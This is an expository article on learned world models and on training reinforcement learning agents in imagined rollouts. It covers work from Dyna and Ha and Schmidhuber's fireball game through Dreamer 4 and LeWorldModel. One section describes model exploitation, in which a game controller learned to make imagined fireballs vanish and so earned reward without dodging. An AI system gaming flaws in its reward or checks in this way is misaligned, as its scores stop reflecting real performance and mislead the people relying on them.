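# Learned world models and training agents in imagined rollouts

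## What it means to train an agent inside a learned model

In machine learning, a world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what it has observed so far and the action it takes. The agent might be a program playing a video game, a robot arm or a driverless car. If the predictions are good enough, the agent can practise inside them. The network predicts the result of each action, the agent adjusts its behaviour, and only the finished behaviour goes into the actual game, robot or car. The idea is decades old, but it became prominent in deep learning after Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a network's predictions. The later Dreamer agents, which practise in a compressed version of what they observe, applied it to a much wider range of tasks.

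### The reinforcement learning loop

The agent practises through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In one simple game that Ha and Schmidhuber used, the player stands at one end of a room and only has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters at the other end. A run lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute. The game has no explicit score, so the reward is one point for every time step the player stays alive. The task counts as solved when average survival over 100 consecutive runs exceeds 750 steps, or roughly 20 seconds.

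At each time step *t* the agent receives an observation *o_t*, here one frame of the screen. Its policy, the function that chooses actions, picks an action *a_t*, such as a step to the left. The game then produces a reward *r_t* and the next frame, and the loop starts again. The policy should maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards and not just the next one:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

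The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99, a player who will never be hit has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100, while a player whom a fireball will kill in 35 steps, about one second, has a return of about 30. If γ is 0, both players have a return of 1, so maximizing return does not teach the policy to move out of the way.

The sum can also be written recursively as G_t = r_t + γ G_{t+1}. The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. Many learning algorithms use this identity to correct the estimated return at one step using the estimate at the next. An agent's value function stores these estimates, one for each state.

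In the strict sense used here, a state contains everything about the past that helps predict what will happen after a given action. A single frame of the fireball game is not a state, because it shows where a fireball is but not which way it is travelling, and the agent may need to stand still or run depending on that direction. Researchers call this lack of information partial observability, and it is the normal condition for any agent that sees through a camera. The agent needs some memory of earlier frames to work out the fireball's direction and speed.

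### Learning with and without a model

Model-free learning improves the policy from real experience alone. The agent plays the fireball game, and the algorithm makes actions more likely when better returns follow them. It never generates the next frame. This approach is simple and has no model whose errors could mislead it, but every improvement to the policy requires steps in the real game.

Model-based learning uses the same experience to fit a predictor as well. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the predictor as

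p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

which is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and action. Under partial observability the agent has no direct access to *s_t*. A second network, the encoder, has to infer it from the history of observations and actions, and what comes out is a latent state: a compressed set of numbers or symbols that stands for what the agent has seen so far.

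The term "world model" is also used more loosely. Zidan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers often mean just a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while other communities mean a general-purpose simulator, and that people still argue over whether large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora qualify. The narrower meaning includes what policy training requires, which is that predictions depend on the agent's actions. An agent can't practice in a generated room, however realistic, if pressing "left" changes nothing in it.

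An agent can use such a model in two ways. One is to plan each time it has to act. In 1990, Thrun, Möller and Linden did this by chaining copies of a learned network. They gave the first copy the first action of a plan, and it predicted the next state and a reward. They passed that state to the second copy with the second action, and continued to the end of the plan. Because the whole chain is differentiable, they could use gradients to adjust the actions and raise the total predicted reward. The agent then carried out the first action of the improved plan and planned again.

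The other use is to train a policy beforehand. The model starts from a recorded situation and predicts what follows the policy's first action. The policy responds to that prediction, the model predicts again, and the process repeats for as many steps as the designer allows. This produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of states, actions and rewards generated without playing the real game. A learning algorithm uses it much as it would use real play. The trained policy can then act in the real environment without searching through possible futures.

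Planning with a learned model and training a policy inside it differ mainly in when the computing happens. A step in the fireball game lasts about 29 milliseconds, and a planner has to complete its whole search within that time at every step, while a trained policy needs only one quick calculation. However, a planner can work out an answer for a situation that is new to it, whereas a policy can only rely on what it learned in training. The two methods are easy to combine, but errors in the model are a more serious problem for policies trained on imagined rollouts, because all of their training happens in an approximation of the real environment.

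### Prediction without labels

A world model learns to predict the next frame of a recording from the current frame and the action that followed it. The recording already contains the next frame, so the network has a correct answer to compare its prediction with at every step, and nobody has to label anything in the images, such as fireballs. Papers often call this training "unsupervised", which can give the wrong idea that there is no correct answer to learn from.

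Training also usually requires recorded actions and a reward. The model needs the actions to learn what they do. A network can learn how fireballs fly from footage of someone else's game, but without a log of the buttons pressed, the footage doesn't show what the left button does. The policy needs the reward to learn which actions to choose. In Ha and Schmidhuber's driving experiment, the world model learned only from frames and actions, and the small controller that chose the actions received the reward. This works as long as the controller practises in the real game. An imagined rollout has no real game to supply the reward, so the designer normally adds an output to the model that predicts it, and trains that output on recorded rewards. For the fireball game, predicting whether the player has died would be enough.

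The most obvious reason to train an agent inside a learned model is that practice in the real world is often slow, damaging or dangerous. A robot arm can only move so fast, its joints wear, and it sometimes breaks what it is holding. A car can't safely learn about collisions by having them. Once a model exists, an agent can practise in as many copies of it as the hardware can run, and crashes there do no physical damage.

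Predicting frames also provides much more training signal than reward does. A 64 by 64 colour frame contains 12,288 numbers, and a network that predicts frames gets an error for each one. The reward is a single number per step, and in the fireball game it is the same at every step until the player dies. Even then, the agent can't tell from the reward which of the last hundred steps was the mistake. Ha and Schmidhuber gave this credit assignment problem as the reason model-free agents of the time typically had networks of only a thousand to a million weights, when the largest deep learning models had up to a billion. They put nearly all the weights into the predictor, where the signal is plentiful, and left very few to be trained on reward.

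However, the pixel count overstates how much useful training signal the model gets. Most of those 12,288 numbers describe walls and floor, and a network can predict nearly all of them correctly while getting the few pixels of an approaching fireball wrong, even though the fireball can kill the agent.

### Recurrent models and Dyna, 1990–1991

Both halves of the method were in print by the early 1990s. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) connected two recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one time step to the next and so acts as a memory. The controller network chose actions, and the model network learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" units that reported the reward. The model minimised the squared difference between its predictions and the actual inputs, and the controller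 minimised the difference between the pain and pleasure units and their desired values.

Training the controller to reduce pain by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in an action would change later pain. The environment does not supply these derivatives, so Schmidhuber used the derivatives of the model's predictions instead. This required the model to predict all the inputs, not only the painful ones, because an action may lead to pain later through something the agent only sees now.

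Schmidhuber described two training schedules. In the sequential version, the model first trains on randomly chosen examples of interaction, then its weights stay fixed while the controller learns. Later work calls this a frozen world model. He warned that this approach fails as soon as the environment changes significantly. In the parallel version, both networks learn at once, so the model's training can focus on situations the controller actually encounters. But the model may then lose what it learned about earlier situations. A worse possibility is deadlock, Schmidhuber's term for when the controller keeps repeating the action that looks best according to an imperfect model, and so never produces the data that would correct the model about the alternatives. To counter this, he proposed adding randomness to the actions and giving extra reward wherever the model's predictions turned out wrong.

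The experiments were small and the results were mixed. In one, a controller had to reproduce the behaviour of a flip-flop, a one-bit memory circuit, guided only by a pain signal after each wrong output. In 20 of 30 runs, it reached an acceptable solution in fewer than a million time steps. In another, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart while receiving positions but no velocities, which are also missing from a single frame of fireballs. Before learning, it balanced the pole for about 25 steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, though the system never became stable indefinitely. The best pole-balancing results came from using a "perfect model", the known equations of the cart and pole, instead of a learned network, so the experiment is better evidence for learning through a model than for learning the model itself.

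The controller in this scheme still acted in the real environment while it learned, with the model supplying derivatives. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, also from 1990, had the model supply experience. He called the design Dyna, and he credited several earlier authors, going back to 1981, with pieces of the idea. In its basic form Dyna repeats this loop:

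1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical.
2. Pick a state *x*. For a real experience, this is the agent's current state.
3. Let the policy choose an action *a*.
4. Obtain the next state *y* and the reward *r*, from the world if the experience is real and from the world model if it is hypothetical.
5. After a real experience, update the world model with *x*, *a*, *y* and *r*.
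6. Move the value estimate *e(x)* closer to *r* + γ*e(y)*.
7. Make action *a* in state *x* more likely if *r* + γ*e(y)* came out higher than *e(x)*, and less likely if it came out lower.
8. Return to step 1.

Steps 6 and 7 are ordinary reinforcement learning and are the same for real and hypothetical experience. Sutton tested the loop on a 6-by-9 maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Without hypothetical steps, the agent learned about only one more square of the route on each trip to the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip. This saved real steps but required far more computation for each one. Sutton returned to the design in 1991. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* stresses that the agent does no planning between perceiving and acting, because it reacts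 using a policy that hypothetical experience has already improved.

Dyna also provided early evidence of how a wrong model affects an agent. Sutton let the agents learn a maze and then changed it. When he blocked the usual path after 1,000 steps, the basic version stopped earning rewards almost entirely. A variant called Dyna-Q, which stores a separate value for each action in each state, found the way round after about 800 more steps. In another maze, he left the old path alone and opened a shortcut. Only a Dyna-Q agent with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found it. The other agents' models did not include the shortcut, so further practice in those models could only confirm the long route. This is the same deadlock Schmidhuber described. An agent tends to correct a model that overestimates reward, because it seeks the reward and doesn't find it, but an underestimate can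 last indefinitely because the agent may never try the actions that would reveal the error.

Those conditions were easy because the model was a table, the agent always knew which square it occupied, and each hypothetical experience lasted a single step, so a wrong prediction never became the input to the next one. An agent that learns from camera images has none of these advantages, and the same three questions apply whether it is playing the fireball game, controlling a robot or driving a car. What information does the model keep from each observation, and does that include the fireball? Does a policy that works in the model also work in the real environment? And where the model is wrong, in which direction do its errors bias the policy?

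## The 2018 system that trained a policy in its own predictions

Ha and Schmidhuber built their agent from three networks, which they called vision, memory and controller. The vision network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, the memory network predicts the next list, and the controller picks an action. They tested the design on two games. CarRacing is a driving game seen from above. The fireball game is Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform that runs on the shooter *Doom*. The fireball controller was trained only in imagined rollouts. The driving controller was trained in the real game, with the world model only supplying its inputs, so only the fireball result is evidence about training in imagined rollouts.

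### Vision: 12,288 numbers become 32 or 64

Ha and Schmidhuber first shrank every frame to 64 by 64 pixels. Their vision network is a variational autoencoder, which learns to copy an image by way of a much shorter code. Its encoder turns the frame into a list of means μ and a list of spreads σ, then draws the code *z* from them using random noise ε:

z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, spread 1)

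A decoder rebuilds the frame from *z* alone. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, plus a penalty that grows as the distribution of codes moves away from a standard Gaussian. The penalty limits how much information a code can carry. It also makes the decoder more robust to unusual codes, which helps when the codes come from the memory network's predictions instead of real frames.

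The code has 32 numbers in the driving game, 384 times fewer than the frame, and 64 in the fireball game, 192 times fewer. It loses some details that matter to the game. For example, rebuilt frames of the fireball game don't reliably show the right number of monsters.

### Memory: a distribution over the next code

The memory network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with a hidden state *h_t*. At each step it outputs

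P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t)

which is a probability distribution over the next code, given the current action, code and hidden state.

A distribution is useful here because games involve chance. Suppose that a monster shoots in one out of ten situations that look identical to the network. A network that had to give a single answer with the smallest squared error would predict the average, which amounts to a tenth of a fireball. Ha and Schmidhuber used a mixture density network instead. For each number in the code, it outputs five Gaussians and a weight π for each:

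p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π₅ N(z; μ₅, σ₅²), where the five weights add up to 1

One Gaussian can cover the values that occur when there is a fireball, and another the values that occur when there isn't. To generate each number in the next code, the program picks a Gaussian according to the weights and draws a value from it. In the driving game, this takes 480 outputs per step: a weight, a mean and a spread for each of five Gaussians, for each of 32 numbers. The program draws the 32 numbers separately, so they agree with one another only as far as the hidden state already determines them.

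The training data for each game came from 10,000 runs with random actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision network on the recorded frames, used it to convert the frames into codes, and trained the memory network on the codes and actions. During training, the memory network received a recorded code at every step, but in an imagined rollout it receives its own previous prediction at every step after the first.

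### Controller: a single layer trained by evolution

The controller is one linear layer:

a_t = W_c [z_t h_t] + b_c

The driving controller computes each action value as a weighted sum of the code and the hidden state, plus a constant. It has 288 inputs, 32 from the code and 256 from the hidden state, and three outputs, for steering, accelerator and brake. With 3 × 288 weights and 3 constants, it has 867 parameters. The fireball controller takes the code and both of the LSTM's internal vectors as inputs. It has one output and no constant, so it has 64 + 512 + 512 = 1,088 parameters. The player moves left if the output is in the lowest third of its range, moves right if it is in the highest third, and otherwise stays put.

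| | Driving game | Fireball game |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the code | 32 | 64 |
| Vision network, parameters | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| Memory network, parameters | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| Controller, parameters | 867 | 1,088 |

Only about one parameter in 5,500 depends on the reward. With so few to set, Ha and Schmidhuber could train the controller without gradients. They used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a method of guided trial and error. As *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) sets out, each generation starts by drawing candidates around a current best guess:

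x_k = m + s · N(0, C)

Here *x_k* is one complete set of controller weights, *m* is the current guess, *s* is an overall step size and *C* is a covariance matrix that sets the shape of the search distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber drew 64 candidates per generation and scored each by its average return over 16 plays. The algorithm then moves *m* to a weighted average of the best candidates and stretches *C* in the directions that led to good scores, so the next generation's candidates spread further in those directions.

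The algorithm needs only the total return of each run, so it doesn't have to work out which action earned which reward. The drawback is the size of *C*, which has a row and a column for every parameter. It has about 750,000 entries for 867 parameters, and would have more than 20 trillion for the 4.8 million weights of the driving world model.

### The driving game: practice in the real environment

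The driving game generates a new track for every run. According to Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the documentation for a current version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points per frame and earns 1,000/N points for each tile it visits, where N is the number of tiles on the track. An agent that visits every tile in 732 frames scores 926.8. The game counts as solved when the agent averages 900 points over 100 runs. An agent that visits every tile scores at least 900 if it finishes within 1,000 frames.

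Ha and Schmidhuber first gave the controller only the code *z*. It scored 632 ± 251 over 100 runs (the second figure is the spread between runs), and the car wobbled and missed the track on sharp corners. Adding the memory network's hidden state raised the score to 906 ± 21. The best earlier entry on the game's public leaderboard scored 838 ± 11, and earlier deep reinforcement learning agents scored between 343 and 652. The pass was narrow, though, and the agent averaged 900.46 over a longer test of 1,024 runs.

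When Ha and Schmidhuber gave the code-only controller a hidden layer, it had 1,443 parameters, more than the full version, but scored only 788 ± 141. The extra parameters that come with the hidden state therefore don't explain the full version's better score. They attributed it to the memory network's use of its hidden state to predict the next code, which gives a controller that reads this state information about what comes next and lets it take corners without planning ahead.

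Tallec and colleagues tested this explanation when they rebuilt the driving agent. They left the memory network at its random initial weights, so it had never learned to predict anything, and trained only the controller. This agent scored 870 ± 120, against 860 ± 120 for their agent with a trained memory network. They think even a random recurrent network retains enough information about previous frames to supply the car's speed, which the code alone lacks. Neither version matched the original 906. They attributed this to having less computing power for the evolution step, so a small benefit from trained predictions could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result undermines the claim that learned prediction accounted for the jump from 632 to 906.

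A frame code alone may also be able to score higher than 632. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) used the same game but gave the policy the encoder's mean μ instead of the noisy sample *z*, and removing the noise improved the results.

The score of 906 seems to be repeatable. A reproduction published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reached 915.9 with the same 867-parameter controller. Its developer's first, simpler attempt had scored about 600. A few details accounted for the difference, such as the balance between the two terms of the autoencoder's loss.

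None of these driving controllers trained in imagined rollouts. Ha confirms this for the original controller in his guide to reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), where he says it trained in the actual game, which made training slower. Each generation took 64 × 16 = 1,024 real runs, and Ha and Schmidhuber needed 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million runs, compared with the 10,000 used to train the world model. The driving result therefore shows that a world model can provide good inputs for a tiny policy, but not that it reduces the need for real experience. Ha and Schmidhuber then put the finished controller into the model's imagined tracks, where it could still drive to some extent. This led them to try the reverse, training in the model and testing in the game.

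### The fireball game: practice only in imagined rollouts

To stand in for the real game's reward, Ha and Schmidhuber gave the memory network one more output, the probability that the player is dead in the next frame. They then wrapped the network in the same programming interface as the real game, so that the controller could run in either without changes. An imagined run goes like this:

1. Start from the code of a recorded first frame.
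2. The controller reads the code and the memory network's internal state and picks an action.
3. The memory network takes in the action and outputs a distribution over the next code, along with the probability of death.
4. If that probability is above 50%, the run ends. Otherwise the controller earns one point.
5. The program draws the next code from the distribution and returns to step 2, up to the limit of 2,100 steps.

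This loop uses no pixels, so the decoder is needed only if a person wants to watch. Ha and Schmidhuber used the fixed 50% cutoff instead of a random draw because death is rare at any single step and they found the cutoff more stable. However, under this rule a player who faces a 40% risk of death at every step never dies.

The model learned much of the game from random play, including that pressing left moves the player left, that the walls stop the player at either side, and that several fireballs can fly along their own paths at once. The best controller survived for an average of 918 steps in the imagined game. In the real game, which it had never played, it averaged 1,092 steps. The task required 750, and the best leaderboard entry had 820. Ha and Schmidhuber note in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, that they used the real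 game only to collect random play for training and never trained a controller in it.

Imagined practice also took little compute. *World models experiments* estimates that the whole fireball experiment takes less than 24 hours from scratch on one GPU and a 64-core machine, and that the controller is decent after 200 generations, or four to five hours. The driving controller needs about three days to reach an average score of 880 and may need weeks to pass 900.

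### Temperature

The controller that scored 1,092 had practised in a version of the imagined game that was deliberately more random than the memory network's own predictions. The setting for this is the temperature τ, which Ha and Schmidhuber took from earlier work on a network that draws sketches. In that work, Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, change the mixture in two ways before drawing from it:

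π̂_k → π̂_k / τ and σ_k² → σ_k² τ

Here π̂_k is the raw score that the network converts into the weight π_k. Dividing the raw scores by τ is equivalent to raising each weight to the power 1/τ and rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.9 to "no fireball" and 0.1 to "fireball". At τ = 1 the program samples from these weights unchanged, and a fireball starts one time in ten. At τ = 0.5 the chance falls to about 1.2%, and at τ = 0.1 to about one in 3.5 billion. At τ = 1.15 it rises to about 13%. The Gaussians also widen as τ increases, so a fireball's path becomes less regular.

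Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it over 100 runs of the real game. The scores are steps survived:

| Temperature τ | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
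| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

At τ = 0.10 the imagined monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. At almost every step, the most likely outcome is that the player is standing in an empty room, and at this temperature the program nearly always draws the most likely outcome. Every policy then survives close to the full 2,100 steps, so evolution has almost no differences in score to select on. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the resulting controller as worse than random play, but the gap is only 17 steps, with spreads of 58 and 108, so it is safer to say that the controller was no better.

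At τ = 1.30, fireballs swerve and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so even good play often goes unrewarded and the controller learns less from it. Its average score of 753 in the real game barely passes. But its scores varied much less than those of the 1.15 controller, which Ha and Schmidhuber took as a sign of a less risky strategy.

Although the controller's weights came entirely from imagined practice, choosing the temperature τ required testing controllers in the real game, where 1.15 worked best. The imagined scores could not have identified this value, because they fall steadily as τ rises, and the highest one came from a controller that had learned nothing.

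The exact value of 1.15 probably doesn't matter much. The table has only one controller per temperature, and another training run could have come out differently. The code that Ha released uses 1.25, and according to *world models experiments* its controller still averages over 900 steps in the real game. Zac Wellmer's reimplementation, run at τ = 1.00, scored 849 ± 499 in the real game, close to the original's 868, but its imagined score was much higher, at 1,465 against 1,145. His version differs in some details, such as drawing deaths at random instead of using the cutoff, but the comparison still shows that an imagined score may reveal little about real performance.

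### Fireballs that never formed

In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the controller had found a way to survive without dodging fireballs. In some imagined runs, its movements kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. This is an early example of model exploitation, in which a policy earns a high predicted return through errors in the world model.

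An imagined fireball exists only as a pattern in the code and the memory network's hidden state, both of which depend on the player's actions. In the real game, stepping left and right cannot put out a fireball. The memory network had learned this only approximately, and only for the movements that occurred in random play. If an unusual sequence of steps led it to predict an empty room, the fireball disappeared, and the controller received the same point per step as it would have for dodging. The evolutionary search selected controllers by score, so it kept those that made these movements.

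Ha and Schmidhuber thought the controller's inputs made the problem worse. The controller reads the memory network's whole internal state, which they compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory as well as the screen. It can therefore learn which movements push that state towards a future without fireballs. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report training a fireball controller without the internal state, so how much that input contributed is unknown. Removing it would also take away the controller's only memory of which way a fireball is moving.

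Ha and Schmidhuber defended against this by raising the temperature, which adds noise to every code and makes it harder to carry out a trick that depends on steering the hidden state precisely. The defence was only partial. In the interactive version of their article, they report that the agent still occasionally puts out fireballs at τ = 1.00. At that setting the controller lasted 277 steps longer in the imagined game than in the real one, while at 1.15 it lasted 174 steps longer in the real one.

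### Random data and the iterative loop

Both world models learned from random play alone. This works in the fireball game because a random player soon sees most of what can happen there, including its own death. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that in harder environments an agent reaches some places only after it has learned to play well. A model that has learned only from random play has no data about those places. They proposed alternating between real and imagined play:

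1. Start with a world model and a controller that have random weights.
2. Let the controller play in the real environment, and save all the actions and observations.
3. Train the world model on these recordings, then train the controller inside it.
4. If the task is still unsolved, go back to step 2.

In this version the world model predicts the next reward and the controller's next action, as well as the next observation and whether the run ends. By predicting the action, the world model gradually learns to imitate the controller. Ha and Schmidhuber hoped that it would learn skills such as walking this way, leaving the small controller free to learn how to use them. They also suggested rewarding the controller in step 2 for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, much as Schmidhuber had proposed in 1990.

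Ha and Schmidhuber expected the size of the memory network to become a limit, because a small LSTM may not be able to store everything recorded over many rounds of play.

The interactive article demonstrates the loop on a small task, in which the agent has to swing up a pendulum that it sees only as pixels. Random actions leave the pole hanging near the bottom, so after the first round the model predicted an upright pole badly. The controller still learned to swing the pole upwards inside this model, and its attempts in the real environment produced the recordings that the model had lacked. Ha and Schmidhuber report that after 20 rounds the model was more accurate and the controller had learned a better policy inside it.

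## Compressing observations: what the code keeps and what it loses

The policy in the 2018 fireball game received 64 numbers in place of each frame, and pictures rebuilt from those numbers did not always show the right number of monsters. The dynamics model can't predict details that the encoder leaves out, and the policy can't learn to react to them. Which details are lost depends mostly on the encoder's training objective. The most common objective, rebuilding the frame, weights every pixel equally, whether or not it affects the reward.

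### The variational autoencoder objective

An autoencoder needs no labels because each frame *o* is its own target. The decoder's weights can store what never changes, such as the walls, so the code *z* only has to hold what varies between frames.

A variational autoencoder, the type that Ha and Schmidhuber used, treats reconstruction as a matter of probability. Its decoder and a fixed prior distribution over codes, *p(z)*, together define how likely each possible frame is, and training should make the recorded frames likely. Computing ln *p(o)* exactly would mean summing over every possible code. The encoder's distribution *q(z|o)* avoids this by proposing plausible codes for the frame. Multiplying and dividing by *q* turns the sum into an average over those codes, and moving the logarithm inside the average can only lower the result (Jensen's inequality):

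ln p(o) = ln E_q[ p(o|z) p(z) / q(z|o) ] ≥ E_q[ ln p(o|z) ] − KL( q(z|o) ‖ p(z) )

Training maximises the right-hand side. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder predicts each pixel as a Gaussian with a fixed spread, this term is the negative squared error, up to a scale and a constant. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the code distribution for this frame is from the prior, and so how much information the code carries. With a standard Gaussian prior, a code number with mean μ and spread σ costs

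½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL penalty on a code number is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because the number then has the same distribution for every frame and carries no information about the frame. At μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 the penalty is about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Making a code number this precise is worthwhile only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the penalty.

Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, derives the same bound for a whole recording. The main change is that the dynamics model's prediction, based on the previous state and action, replaces the fixed prior:

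KL( q(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) ‖ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) )

The penalty now applies only to what the new frame adds to the prediction. A fireball halfway along a straight path adds little to the penalty because the previous state already implies its position, while a flickering background adds a lot at every step. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder before the memory network, so its training did not depend on prediction.

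The DreamerV3 agent splits this penalty into two parts (Hafner et al., 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). One part, with weight 1, moves the prediction towards the code, and the other, with weight 0.1, moves the code towards the prediction. Too much of the second would produce codes that are easy to predict because they are nearly empty, so both parts switch off once the divergence falls below 1 nat. Previously, the penalty had to be strong for detailed 3D scenes, to strip out useless detail, and weak for games with still backgrounds, where single pixels can matter. Hafner et al. found that the small weight and the 1-nat floor together worked for both.

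### Discrete codes

A code can also consist of symbols. In vector quantisation, the encoder outputs a vector *z_e* for each region of the frame, and the program replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook *e_1*, *e_2*, and so on:

k = argmin_j ‖ z_e − e_j ‖

The code then needs only the index *k*. With 512 codebook entries, an 8 by 8 grid of indices holds at most 64 × 9 = 576 bits, compared with 98,304 bits for a 64 by 64 colour frame. Picking the nearest entry has no useful derivative, so training copies the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder, which is called a straight-through gradient. Extra loss terms pull the codebook entries and the encoder's outputs towards each other.

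DreamerV3 uses categorical latents, which need no codebook. Its encoder outputs several lists of probabilities, and the model samples one category from each, again with straight-through gradients. A code of 32 samples, each from 32 categories, would hold at most 160 bits. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every list so that no probability can reach zero and make the KL divergence spike.

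Discrete codes make it easier to predict events that may or may not happen. The dynamics model can give "fireball" a probability of 0.1 and then sample one outcome or the other, without the mixture of Gaussians that Ha and Schmidhuber needed to avoid predicting an average of the two. A transformer can also process a sequence of code indices much as it processes words. The drawback is that rounding to the nearest codebook entry makes two fireball positions indistinguishable if they share that entry.

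### Masked autoencoding in Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, the next version of the agent, went back to continuous codes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train its tokenizer on video first and then freeze it. The tokenizer is a transformer, and it learns by masked autoencoding:

1. Cut each frame into patches, and draw a dropout probability *p* for that frame, uniformly between 0 and 0.9.
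2. Replace each patch, with probability *p*, by a learned placeholder.
3. Let the encoder combine the surviving patches with information from earlier frames, and collect the result in a set of latent tokens.
4. Project these tokens to fewer numbers and squash each one to between −1 and 1. This is the code.
5. Rebuild the frame from the code and compare it with the original.

The loss is the squared error plus 0.2 times LPIPS, a perceptual loss that passes the original and reconstructed images through a pretrained vision network and compares the network's internal activations. Squared error alone favours blur because averaging several possible textures avoids a large error at any pixel. The perceptual loss penalises the blurred average because it doesn't resemble any of the textures.

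On average 45% of the patches are missing, so the encoder has to represent how the parts of a scene fit together rather than compress each patch separately. Because *p* is sometimes close to zero, the encoder also trains on nearly complete frames like those it will receive in use. Hafner and colleagues found that masking made the dynamics model's generated videos more spatially consistent. Masking does less to preserve small objects. If the only patch containing a fireball is missing, and no earlier frame shows the fireball, the encoder can't infer it from the rest of the image.

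### Two pixels out of 4,096

Suppose a greyscale frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, contains a fireball that covers two pixels and differs from the wall behind it by the full range of 1. If the decoder paints wall in its place, the average squared error rises by

2 × 1² / 4,096 ≈ 0.0005

Now replace the wall with leaves moving in the wind, and suppose the decoder is off by 0.1 at each of the other 4,094 pixels. They add

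4,094 × 0.1² / 4,096 ≈ 0.01

The leaves contribute about 20 times as much to the loss as the missing fireball. Cutting the error per background pixel from 0.1 to 0.0975 would lower the loss as much as drawing the fireball. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to make a network with limited capacity encode the one object that can kill the player.

A still background helps keep the fireball in the code, because the decoder can memorise the background and the fireball becomes the largest remaining error. But the KL penalty can still remove it. If the decoder's spread is 1 per pixel, drawing the fireball improves the reconstruction term by 1 nat. Specifying which of 4,096 positions it occupies, without an earlier frame, adds about ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats to the KL penalty, so the best code leaves it out. With a spread of 0.1, the gain is 100 nats, so the best code keeps it. Whether the code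 includes the fireball can therefore depend on the decoder's spread, a setting unrelated to the game. Small objects do disappear in practice, as the ball in the Atari game *Pong* has in some learned models.

One remedy is to keep the decoder but reweight the pixels in its loss. In *From Observations to Events* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues use an automatic detector to flag pixels whose brightness departs from its recent pattern. They reduce the reconstruction loss on unflagged pixels and also train the model to predict the flags. Adding this to existing world models raised their scores by 10% to 45% across several benchmarks. The method suits scenes where something moves against a still background, such as a fireball crossing a wall. A background of moving leaves is harder because it changes too, and when too much of the frame changes at once, the method returns to the ordinary loss.

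### Predicting the next embedding

Joint-embedding models have no decoder. The encoder turns the current frame and the next one into codes, usually called embeddings, and a predictor estimates the second embedding from the first and the action. Because the loss compares embeddings rather than pixels, the encoder can discard details that are impossible to predict.

In a joint-embedding method, the encoder can make prediction perfect by giving every frame the same embedding. This failure is called collapse, and every such method needs some way to prevent it.

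Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, do so with a single extra term:

L = ‖ ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1} ‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg penalises a batch of embeddings *Z* for deviating from a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Testing this directly is difficult for embeddings of 192 numbers, so the method projects them onto 1,024 random directions and tests each one-dimensional projection. A collapsed encoder fails the test in every direction because all its embeddings land on the same point.

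The model has 15 million parameters and learns from recorded frames and actions, without rewards, in a few hours on one GPU. Maes and colleagues tested it by planning towards a goal image in four simulated tasks. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, the model's success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier joint-embedding model with a seven-term loss. It also beat DINO-WM, which relies on a large pretrained encoder, on two of the four tasks, and planned up to 48 times faster. But PLDM and DINO-WM both did better on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple scene varies in too few ways to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. If so, pushing the codes towards a Gaussian to prevent collapse would distort them.

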